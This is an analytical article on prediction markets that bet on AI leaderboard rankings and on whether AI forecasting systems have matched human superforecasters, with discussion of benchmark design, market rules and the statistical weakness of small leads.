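Trading in bets on AI models came to about $20 million in August 2025, according to *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025). A contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 66 cents implies a probability of about 66%. *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (Lance!, 2026) describes a market on the exchange Kalshi about which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. By 14 August, traders had exchanged $8.7 million. The prices implied a 66% chance for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 9.4% for xAI's Grok.

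"Best AI" in this market means first place on the Arena leaderboard. The contract's price therefore reflects traders' expectations about a published ranking, not about capability, and private testing and tuning for voters' tastes affect that ranking.

Even an accurate ranking doesn't show how large the lead is. Suppose two models each have a rating based on 3,000 votes, with a standard error of 6.3 points. If one is truly 10 points better, it will rank first about 87% of the time, so a contract that pays $1 if it ranks first should cost about 87 cents. But a 10-point lead means that users prefer its answers only 51.4% of the time, a difference they would hardly notice.

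A market's detailed rules can matter too, because two markets on the "top" model could pay out on different companies on the same day. According to the rules reproduced by Struct, a $5 million market on Polymarket, another exchange, used the Arena ranking of 30 June 2026 without "style control", a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Accrue reports that a market on the same leaderboard at the end of 2025 used the adjusted scores and settled ties by the alphabetical order of company names.

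Money also gives people a new reason to manipulate the votes. In the talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) repeats stories of companies hiring voters who recognise a model by a hidden signal in its answers, but offers no proof. Heiner works for Surge AI, which runs competing evaluations.

A market on a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten avoids the problem of voters' tastes but not the other problems. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports on a Kalshi market about which company will have the top coding score on LiveBench on 31 December 2026. In late August, Anthropic led OpenAI by 85.99 to 83.94, and traders gave it a nearly 60% chance of finishing first. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, mostly because OpenAI might release a new coding model in time. The panel also saw a 9.5% chance that a company with no contract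 in the market would win, which would make every contract worthless.

Other markets take bets on announcements. The Information has reported odds of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce within the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could announce this without having developed it, or develop it without announcing it.

### AI forecasters and the claim of parity

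An evaluator could also ask AI models for estimates, which are cheap and can be collected by the hundred within hours. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests models on future events, so the answers can't be in their training data. It has "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and "dataset" questions, generated from records such as share prices and protest counts. In the first test, on 200 questions, superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001).

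AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. Cassi AI's system, which combines forecasts from several models, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

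Good Judgment objected in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Its business depends on human superforecasters, but its objections deserve checking:

- The human forecasts date from July 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. The institute bridges the gap statistically and accepts that this becomes less reliable with time.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals.
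- Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data.
- AI systems may copy the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum author, tested the last objection on 423,396 market forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and none did significantly better after a correction for the 527 comparisons. On ForecastBench's scale, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

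So most AI systems would have done better by copying the market prices exactly. But copying can't explain the results for Cassi AI, which scored about 76.6, or the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices and scored 75.6. Only these two entries looked better than the market before the correction, and both had attracted attention before Dominus tested them.

The one-point lead between them is weak evidence. In the squared-error units underlying the scale, it is 0.0047, while each score has a standard error of about 0.009. If the errors of different AI systems have a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer among three equally good systems would gain about as much as this lead by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who said that with enough attempts, one system will eventually pass the human score by chance. Early rankings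 have also been unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still was a month later.

FutureEval avoids the problem of old human forecasts because professionals and bots answer the same questions each season. The bots' team was 20.0 points behind the professionals' team in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. By the summer it was 0.26. These results agree with ForecastBench that the best AI teams are now close to the best human teams. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots in the summer and took the top four places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

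An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting firm, describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

Trading results vary even more. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six frontier models traded with real money on Kalshi and lost between 16% and 30.8%. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was one of the best returns in Kalshi's history, so the story is an extreme example of reporting the best of many attempts.

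### Have these methods worked on questions about AI?

Of these methods, only pooled human forecasts have a substantial record on AI progress. The 2022 tournament produced large misses, but AI Digest's forecasts for 2025 were mostly close.

These records also allow a small test of the pooling rules. For AI's gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad, the mean of the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% is 5.5%, with a Brier score of 0.89. The geometric mean of their odds gives 4.5%, which scores 0.91, and raising those odds to the power of 1.5 gives 1.0%, which scores 0.98. On the three questions about OpenAI's danger ratings in AI Digest's survey, the same exponent would have raised the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. The exponent made the forecasts slightly worse in these cases, but four questions are too few to settle which rule is best.

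In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Several systems had matched that score by July 2026. If one of them clearly beats it before 2028, all three groups will again have been too cautious.

The evidence for AI forecasters is less direct. FutureEval covers AI along with science, health and geopolitics, but its comparison between professionals and bots combines all subjects (Metaculus, 2026). A bot could match the professionals overall and still share people's past caution about AI benchmarks, since it reads the same articles. Bots built on the same few models may also have highly correlated errors, so pooling fifty of them could add little.

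Officials and buyers often need conditional forecasts, such as how much a model's capability would rise if its developer doubled the computing budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Until there are newer results, an evaluator can start a record of AI systems' accuracy with little effort by asking several of them to predict each new model's independent scores before testers publish them, and comparing their errors with those of a forecast from the trend.
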